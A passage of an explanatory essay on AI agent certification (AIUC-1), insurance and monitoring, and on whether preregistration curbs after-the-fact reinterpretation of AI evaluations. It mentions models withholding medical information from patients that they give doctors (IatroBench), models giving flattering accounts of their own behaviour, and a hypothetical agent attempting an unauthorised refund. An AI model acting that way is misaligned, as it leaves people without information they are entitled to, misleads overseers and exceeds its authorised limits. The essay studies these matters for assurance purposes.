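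Frequent revision is sensible because attacks change quickly, but it makes certificates harder to compare. A certificate that AIUC issues just before an update could be four versions old by the time it expires. If one vendor qualified in January and another in August, a buyer needs to know which requirements and simulated attacks each faced. Version numbers identify only the requirements. To make the results comparable, AIUC would also have to keep some tests unchanged or run old and new tests together for a while.

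### Operating limits and partial reassessment

In its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC explained how it thinks certificates should account for change. The Board was consulting on how financial institutions should adopt AI.

AIUC proposes that each institution define an "operating envelope", meaning the tasks, users, data, tools, spending limits and human approvals within which it has authorised a system to work. A change is material if it could reasonably alter the risk, weaken a safeguard, take the system outside its envelope, or undermine an earlier conclusion about the system. AIUC's long list of examples includes most of the retest triggers that the retailer would use for models, prompts and tools. It also includes a new customer population, a new line of business and a newly identified capability, all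 of which can arise without anyone editing the system.

After a material change, the institution would work out which risks, safeguards, tests and approvals the change affects. AIUC generally prefers a partial reassessment to a full one, provided the institution can show that the change doesn't affect the rest. If the change takes the system outside its envelope, the institution should reconsider whether to use the system before expanding its use.

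For the retailer, the June edit asking for shorter replies would probably stay inside the envelope, so a partial reassessment might be enough. The payment tool in September would be outside it, because in January the agent could only write about refunds. The second-hand marketplace in November would add new customers and a new line of business, so the retailer should reconsider its approval then too, even though the software is the same.

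It is hard to show that a change has left something unaffected. Anthropic's word limits seemed to affect only style until broader tests found a loss of quality. AIUC does not say how much evidence would be enough, and an institution in a hurry will be tempted to treat only the part it has just changed as affected. The random sample that the retailer runs after a partial retest would be an inexpensive check here too.

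AIUC also wants an assurance record to name the configuration, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, the unresolved findings, and the events that require reassessment. The record would show whether the system is approved, restricted, suspended or due for review. In one hypothetical case, an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The institution would limit the tools and amounts available to the agent, an independent tester would try to make it exceed those limits, and the report would record the acceptance criteria, the findings and any retest.

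These are recommendations to the Board, and they are more demanding than AIUC-1's July requirements, which let companies decide which changes need formal review. AIUC also acknowledges that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular customer has configured and controlled the system properly, which is an important qualification to the ElevenLabs announcement.

### Who chooses the test, and who marks it

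In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser objects that the standard does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which of its agents to certify. A vendor could certify a simple agent with few tools and advertise the certificate beside a more dangerous product. Buyers can protect themselves by asking exactly which agent, model version, tools and data flows the audit covered. Zeltser warns that if the answer is vague, the certificate probably does not cover what the buyer will use.

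The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business, which gives them a reason to be quick and lenient. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, and others such as BSI now offer the audits too. More auditors should make audits cheaper, but they also give a vendor more chances to find a lenient one. The scheme has at least one safeguard. According to a consultant's listing on AWS, its impartiality rules prevent an auditor from also preparing the client for the audit.

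Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of roles the most serious concern. The company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

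AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. This argument is reasonable to the extent that AIUC pays the claims. But in the ElevenLabs announcement, AIUC says that unnamed "leading insurers" offer the cover. If those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC's incentive is weaker, though it would still want to keep their business. Losses may also take years to appear, while a certificate brings in revenue now. AIUC could strengthen its argument by publishing its share of each loss and letting an independent laboratory repeat a sample of its tests.

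In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". For example, if AIUC's simulations miss one kind of failure, every certified agent may have it. This is similar to the shared-model problem that insurers face.

In October 2026 the American accountants' professional body AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used report on a service company's controls (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The AICPA is an established outside body, but its involvement would answer Zeltser's main objection only if somebody other than AIUC also checked the technical tests.

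### Monitoring as a condition of cover

The British law firm Browne Jacobson expects insurers to demand continuous monitoring of AI systems. *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, its August 2026 article, suggests that monitoring could make up for the missing claims history. An insurer would receive error rates, drift alarms and records of updates throughout the year instead of a questionnaire at renewal. The firm expects that companies without monitoring may face lower coverage limits, a larger share of each loss, or no cover.

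This is a forecast about the market. Munich Re's requirement for vendors that depend on outside models is the clearest existing example, and it comes from the company's own description of its approach, not from a published contract. The evidence for other practices varies in the same way:

| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agreeing a measure and threshold before cover starts | Munich Re describes this as its method, and Mosaic sells cover on this basis |
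| Reviewing how the client updates and monitors its model | Munich Re describes this as part of its assessment |
| Changing the threshold or fee when an outside model gets worse | Munich Re describes this as an option |
| Using certification tests to support cover | AIUC has announced a policy for ElevenLabs |
| Excluding generative AI from general liability policies | ISO has issued standard forms, and insurers have added them to policies |
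| Refusing cover to companies that do not monitor | Browne Jacobson expects this |
| Reassessing only the affected parts after a change | AIUC recommends this to financial institutions |

Monitoring could also cause disputes. Browne Jacobson expects them over gaps in the logs, slow responses to alarms, and problems that were visible in the data before a claim. A company might therefore decide that it is safer not to monitor its system closely. An insurer can reduce this temptation by stating in the policy that promptly reporting a problem will not invalidate the cover, and by setting a deadline for the client to respond to an alarm.

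### Do insurers publish their predictions?

Munich Re, Mosaic and AIUC have publicly described their products, but the descriptions contain no predicted test results or loss estimates that a reader could later compare with what happened. Insurers presumably make this comparison privately, because an insurer that kept underestimating its losses would eventually run out of money. But clients and regulators can learn little from a private comparison, and they cannot tell from a rise in premiums after a bad year whether the insurer estimated poorly or was unlucky.

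An insurer could publish a useful check on its estimates without identifying any client. Suppose it sells 200 guarantees and registers that it expects four payouts. If the guarantees are independent and the estimates are right, the chance of nine or more payouts is about 2%. The insurer would also need to report how many of the guarantees depend on the same model, since nine payouts caused by one bad update would be evidence of only one mistake.

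AIUC could similarly register the failure rate it expects for each kind of attack before each quarterly round of tests, and afterwards publish the combined results for all certified agents. Buyers would learn how often certified agents fail, and insurers could see how accurately AIUC predicts failure rates.

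## Whether registering expectations prevents reinterpretation afterwards

Suppose AIUC did register the failure rates it expected, and then found twice as many failures. It could still blame an unusual round of attacks, or publish results only for the kinds of attack it had predicted well. Registration is useful if it makes people do this less often, or at least lets others notice. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have compared registered studies with unregistered ones, and several AI evaluations from 2026 report in detail how closely they followed their plans.

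### Evidence from medicine, psychology and economics

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the one result by which researchers agree to judge a trial. Of the 25 published later, after ClinicalTrials.gov had opened, only two (8%) did. The researchers in the later trials had registered their primary outcomes in advance. Twelve of these trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, and without registration the researchers could have presented one of those benefits as the main result.

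A comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed. Ordinary heart care improved, so a new treatment had less to add, and researchers may already have tested the most promising drugs. Kaplan and Irvin did find evidence against two other explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry funding made no difference to the chance of success.

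In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports, which journals had accepted before the results existed, with a random sample of 152 ordinary studies from the same era. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary studies and 44% of the registered reports.

A simple calculation shows why 96% is hard to believe. If a share t of the hypotheses is true and researchers use the usual 5% error rate, then

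share of positive results = t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary studies had been true, the studies would have needed an average power of 96%, far more than most psychology experiments have. The 44% is easier to explain, because studies with a power of 80% would produce it if about half of their hypotheses were true.

The gap between 96% and 44% still overstates what registration does. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often because somebody doubted the original findings. Among those that tested new ideas, 50% had positive results. The journals had also promised to publish whatever the researchers found, so the format removes the pressure to get a positive result as well as the freedom to change the analysis.

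Ordinary preregistration, without that promise, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and did not find fewer positive results among the registered studies. The registered studies tended to have larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect and may have hidden some of the benefit.

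Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. An unusual number of results just past the threshold for significance is a sign of p-hacking. Registered and unregistered trials showed no meaningful difference, but trials that had also filed a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. A registration that gives only a title and a general aim leaves a researcher free to choose the analysis later. Economists who write complete plans may also be more careful in other ways, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

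Researchers often depart from detailed plans too. In *Comparing Dream to Reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. In medicine, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) ran a project called *COMPare*, which compared the reported and registered outcomes of 67 trials in five leading journals. In 58 trials, they found discrepancies that called for a correction letter, and the journals published only 23 of the letters. Researchers added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing that these were new.

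None of these projects randomly assigned researchers to register or not, so careful researchers may simply be more likely to register, and the questions people register may differ from those they don't. The studies of deviations avoid this problem by comparing each report with its own plan, but they measure how closely researchers followed their plans and can't show what the same researchers would have done without one. The evidence best fits the view that a detailed plan restrains researchers somewhat, and does more when somebody else compares it with the report.

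### Six machine-learning researchers try a template

There is much less evidence from machine learning. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) designed a two-part registration form and watched six doctoral students use it. Before training a model, the researcher records the question, the outcome to predict, the data, any changes to the data, the measure of success and the baselines. Before testing the model, they record its final settings, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes since the first part.

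One of their examples shows why the first part comes so early. A researcher predicting how far social-media posts will spread could ask whether a post will get at least ten reposts, and report an accuracy close to 100%. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. The first figure looks better mainly because few posts get ten reposts. Someone who tried both during training could publish the first result and omit the second without using the test data.

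In the study, each student had a 90-minute video session to predict depression among American teenagers from a survey. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to their choices on the form. One wanted to register two different versions of the problem, and three had trouble deciding how to fill in missing answers. Others named a standard measure but forgot to say whether they would report it for each group or averaged across groups. Students working alone, without researchers on the call to prompt them, would probably have filed vaguer plans.

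One student registered on the form that missing answers would be replaced with the mean, later came to prefer the most common answer, but kept the mean because of the protocol. Five of the six students saw some value in the procedure, and four said it would reduce the machine-learning equivalent of p-hacking.

The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test accuracy were lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan and not report scores from repeated use of the test data. The other three described steps that would reuse the test data, such as trying a smaller model or different settings and checking whether the score improved. This reuse would be acceptable only if they reported it as exploration. Two of these three also thought they should be able to keep updating the registration.

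The study involved six students from one university, used a hypothetical question and had no comparison group, so it doesn't establish how common this is. It does show that a person can complete the form and still miss its purpose. A hidden release set, like the retailer's, guards against this even if the engineers misunderstand the form.

### Findings that disappeared on new data

Several registered AI evaluations from 2026 show in more detail what plans do in practice. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general.

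The researchers split most of their data into development and test sets. After seeing the development results, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes for the test set, with numerical limits and the wording they would use to report a failed expectation. Nine expectations held, one held partly and three failed.

Two of the failed expectations had looked like attractive discoveries in the development data. One way of predicting behaviour from practice scenarios improved by 0.22 on a correlation scale when the scenario writer saw the real test questions, but the change was −0.01 in the test data. Self-knowledge also seemed to be concentrated in two evaluations, where models predicted themselves better than they predicted others by 0.21 and 0.17. In the test data, these differences were −0.11 and 0.03. The separate test data revealed both mistakes, and registration made them hard to leave out of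 the paper.

The third failure was that the study did not show, as the plan required, that the largest models' advantage in describing themselves was smaller than 0.05. The measured advantage was 0.02, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17. Blandfort and Pawar therefore claim only that they detected no improvement, which is the right reading of such a wide interval.

Nine out of 13 is a less impressive record than it sounds. The researchers set many of the limits by adding some slack to the development result. For example, they expected the correlation between self-reports and behaviour to be at most 0.17, and it was 0.03. The test part also used the same models and mostly the same evaluations. Predicting the results for an untested model would have been much harder.

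Registration also did not keep a later analysis out of the abstract, which describes as "robust" the finding that models give more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. On harmful behaviours, the difference was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results. They had registered only the expectation that models would not overstate their own rates on average. The body of the paper labels the comparison as descriptive, but the abstract does not. The plan is also in the researchers' own code repository, so outsiders have to trust them about when they wrote it.

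### Checks and measures that nobody ran

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether models withhold medical information from patients but give it to doctors. Its plan was on the Open Science Framework before the main data existed, as was the plan for Gringras's study of scaffolds. The benchmark presents 22 clinical problems in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor, along with other scenarios. Graders score each answer from 0 to 4 for omission harm, the harm from leaving out something the person needs.

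The main grader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six models under test. It rated answers to patients an average of 0.38 points worse than answers to doctors. The plan was for doctors to check these scores, and for the grader's instructions to change if agreement fell below a set level. That check never took place. Instead, two doctors graded 100 answers using the simpler instructions given to a second grader, Gemini 3 Flash, and their grades were compared with that model's.

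Opus also scored only seven of those 100 answers, giving them an average of 1.43, while the doctors' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. The doctors' instructions capped the score at 1 if an answer offered any practical way forward, which may explain much of the difference. Seven answers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference suggests that the missing check is important. The size of the finding also depends on the grader. When Gemini 3 Flash grades the answers, the overall gap is 0.22 and comes largely from one model, Llama 4, while the gap for Opus's own answers falls from 0.65 to 0.06.

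The paper's list of deviations reveals more:

- Opus was supposed to grade every answer from the main run, with pilot data left out. It graded 245 of 3,600, and 540 of the 785 scores in the analysis come from the pilot.
- All six models appear to confirm the first hypothesis, that they cause substantial omission harm. Under the registered analysis only five do, because the plan excluded empty answers and GPT-5.2 had produced many of them.
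- The p-value of 0.003 for the gap between patients and doctors comes from a pooled test that Gringras added. The registered tests took each model separately, and three of five were significant after correction.

Without the registration, readers would have had no reason to ask why doctors had not checked Opus. But nothing required the author to run the check before publishing, and the results summary still lists the first hypothesis as supported, with the registered result in a footnote. The plan also did not prevent ordinary data-handling errors. Earlier versions of the paper compared the two graders partly on different answers to the same questions.

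Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification*, departed even further from their plan. They tested whether a system that answers questions from stored documents reveals more personal data when a question contains a cultural stereotype about the person. Their registered main measure was the share of answers to summary requests that still revealed the data after a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, but they never measured this. Before filtering, summary requests revealed the data 96% to 100% of the time, so stereotypes could hardly have increased the rate.

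The researchers had planned to measure the risk from a finished system. They switched to direct questions and a simpler filter, and counted leaks before filtering, so they measured a model's raw output instead. They list eight deviations from their plan and call none of their results confirmatory. This is more candid than most papers, probably as a direct result of having a plan.

Even after the switch, the result for the Latin American group was the reverse of the prediction. Questions with a stereotype produced leaks 70% of the time and control questions 80% (p = 0.006). Under the plan, the control rate was supposed to be within 3 points of the rate for neutral questions, which was 75%, so the 5-point gap helped show that something was wrong. The controls had used only three phrases. When the researchers tried seven others, the control rate fell to 70% and the difference between control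 and stereotype questions disappeared.

The researchers also found that in 17 of 20 answers to questions about names, the model repeated a name that was already in the question, which the registered measure could count as a leak. Leaving names out was sensible, but they did it after seeing the answers, and the p-value for the same group rose to 0.039, above their corrected limit of 0.0125.

A small pilot might have revealed both the near-100% leak rate and the repeated names. Li and colleagues fixed their plan before running any pilot, so they committed themselves to a measure they had never tried. The plan is still private. They say they will release it once a venue accepts the paper, because reviewers must not know who they are. But registration services can publish plans anonymously, as Hofman and colleagues point out, so the plan did not need to stay private. Until its release, readers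 have only the researchers' own list of what changed.

### A rule that downgraded every claim

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports four registered studies of automatic searches for a better harness (roughly, a scaffold). Each search changes the prompts around a model and keeps changes that raise the model's score. In the fourth study, Xu and Chen tested what happens when most of the examples used in the search have the same correct answer.

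Its plan had an unusually strict rule that, after any recorded deviation, the researchers could describe their results but not claim to have confirmed anything. The plan also required them to log a hash of every request before the first run on the replication data, but they produced the hashes during the runs. They disclosed this beforehand in an addendum, said it changed nothing about the requests or the analysis, and did not call it a deviation.

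After Xu and Chen had read the results, a review by the AI tool Codex concluded that it was one. They accepted this and withdrew the label "met" from five of their 12 claims. They then reran the analysis, and all 8,426 numbers in it stayed the same.

The rule prevented the team from excusing its deviation as harmless, as it was meant to. A team with good results can nearly always make that argument, and here it would have been strong. But the rule treats a late log the same as a new measure of success, which would give a less honest team a strong reason to leave deviations unrecorded. The retailer could instead downgrade only the claims that a deviation might have affected, and let an outsider who has not seen the results decide which those are.

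The studies also show the limits of a private record. The researchers froze their plans by recording a hash and a timestamp in their own code repository. They also registered the fourth plan on the Open Science Framework, but the registration became public only when they posted the paper. Until then, nobody outside the team could have noticed if the study had gone unpublished.

Researchers can honestly timestamp a plan and still have some idea of what the results will be. Before freezing their first plan, Xu and Chen ran a pilot that showed the likely direction of two of their four hypotheses, and they changed the main comparisons for one of them twice after seeing the pilot's rates. This is a legitimate use of a pilot, and they disclose it. But when those two hypotheses held, the results were less surprising than "preregistered" might suggest.

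### Objections and replies

Many researchers fear that registration will slow down exploratory work, and they are right about early work, where a plan would change every day. One of the six students worried that registration would limit creativity, and others mentioned the time it takes. Another student complained that it would have ruled out an earlier project on how a type of neural network behaves, then realised while talking that the project had been exploratory and hadn't needed a plan. The retailer needs a plan only for the tests that decide a release, not for its engineers' experiments.

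A plan can also be too vague to restrain anyone, as the economics trials suggest, or its author can write it after seeing the results. A template reduces vagueness if someone rejects incomplete answers, as the researchers in the student study did. Backdating is harder to rule out. One of the students suggested timestamping every step of data preparation and training, which would make a false account harder to construct. Where possible, it is better still to register the plan before the model exists, as one team did for models released later in 2026.

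A team can register a threshold that it is sure to pass. Xu and Chen unintentionally show how easy a test can be. They deliberately put known faults into a testing process and checked whether repeating the test would reproduce the same distortion. It did in nine of 20 cases, but their paper acknowledges that in seven of those nine, the design itself fixed the quantity they were measuring. Registration cannot prevent easy predictions, but it does put them on record. If the retailer registered "no release above 20%" for an agent that had failed 1.8% of the time, its insurer could see at once that the threshold was meaningless.

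The wrong baseline has a similar effect. In Xu and Chen's second study, the search raised a model's accuracy from 20% to about 54%, comfortably passing the registered comparison. But always giving the most common answer would also have scored 54%. The second plan had no confirmatory test against this baseline, but the third did, which is a good argument for improving plans from one study to the next.

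Registration helps even less when the measure is faulty. The work that led to these studies found a harness that seemed to help, and the gain held up on a second batch of questions. In later audits, the team discovered that the software had been sending the model the correct answer along with each question. The second batch went through the same software, so registering that test would not have helped. The team found the fault by comparing the length of each request with the length it should have had. Checks like this can be written into a registered plan.

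A team can also register a study, dislike the result and never publish it. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared FDA records of 74 trials with the published literature. Of the 38 trials with positive results, 37 were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. The FDA's records did not prevent this, but they made it possible to measure. AI has no comparable list of planned evaluations, and outsiders can't use plans kept in a company's own files to count how many evaluations went unpublished.

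### Would registered reports work for AI?

With a registered report, the journal agrees to publish the results before they are known, so they are less likely to go unpublished and researchers gain little by reinterpreting a disappointing one. Reviewers also see the design while it can still be changed. A reviewer of the privacy study might have asked why some questions already contained the name whose leakage the study was measuring.

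NeurIPS held workshops on this approach in 2020 and 2021, but Hofman and colleagues consider it harder to run than ordinary registration because someone has to find qualified reviewers for every plan. Delay is an even bigger problem for tests of particular products. If review takes four months, the vendor may have replaced the model before the experiment starts, and a company about to release an update will not wait.

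Registered reports are therefore best suited to questions that will outlast a single model, such as whether a test score predicts failures in real use. For a release decision, the retailer could adopt the most useful part of the format by having an outside auditor review the plan in a few days and commit to sending the insurer the result, whatever it is. This would prevent the retailer from hiding a bad result and still give it an answer in time.

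### How to check a registered evaluation against its report

A plan restrains people more if they expect somebody to read it. The retailer's insurer, or anyone else who has to rely on a registered test, can do this in eight steps:

1. **Get the plan itself.** A statement that a study was preregistered is not enough. Find out who recorded the date, when the plan became visible to outsiders, and what the team had already seen by then, including pilot results.
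2. **List the commitments before reading the results.** For each claim, write down the system, cases, measure, exclusions, analysis, threshold and promised action. If the plan leaves one of these open, note that the team was free to choose it later.
3. **Match each commitment to the report.** Mark it as done, changed or missing. Look especially for promised checks of the grader, because a missing check leaves no odd number behind to attract attention.
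4. **Work backwards from the headlines.** Take every finding in the abstract or press release and look for it in the plan. If it isn't there, treat it as exploratory, however strong the evidence looks.
5. **Date each change.** A change that the team made before seeing any results is much less worrying than one it made afterwards. If the report gives no date, assume the later one.
6. **Ask for the registered result.** When a team has changed its analysis, it can usually run the original one too. If the two disagree, give the registered one more weight unless the team can show that it was faulty.
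7. **Judge how hard the test was.** Compare the prediction with a simple guess, such as no change since the last version, and the threshold with earlier scores. Then read some of the raw answers to see whether the measure counts the right thing.
8. **Look for missing tests.** Ask for a list of every plan the team registered and every run it started. If a registered test has no result, the team should explain why before anyone relies on the tests that it did report.
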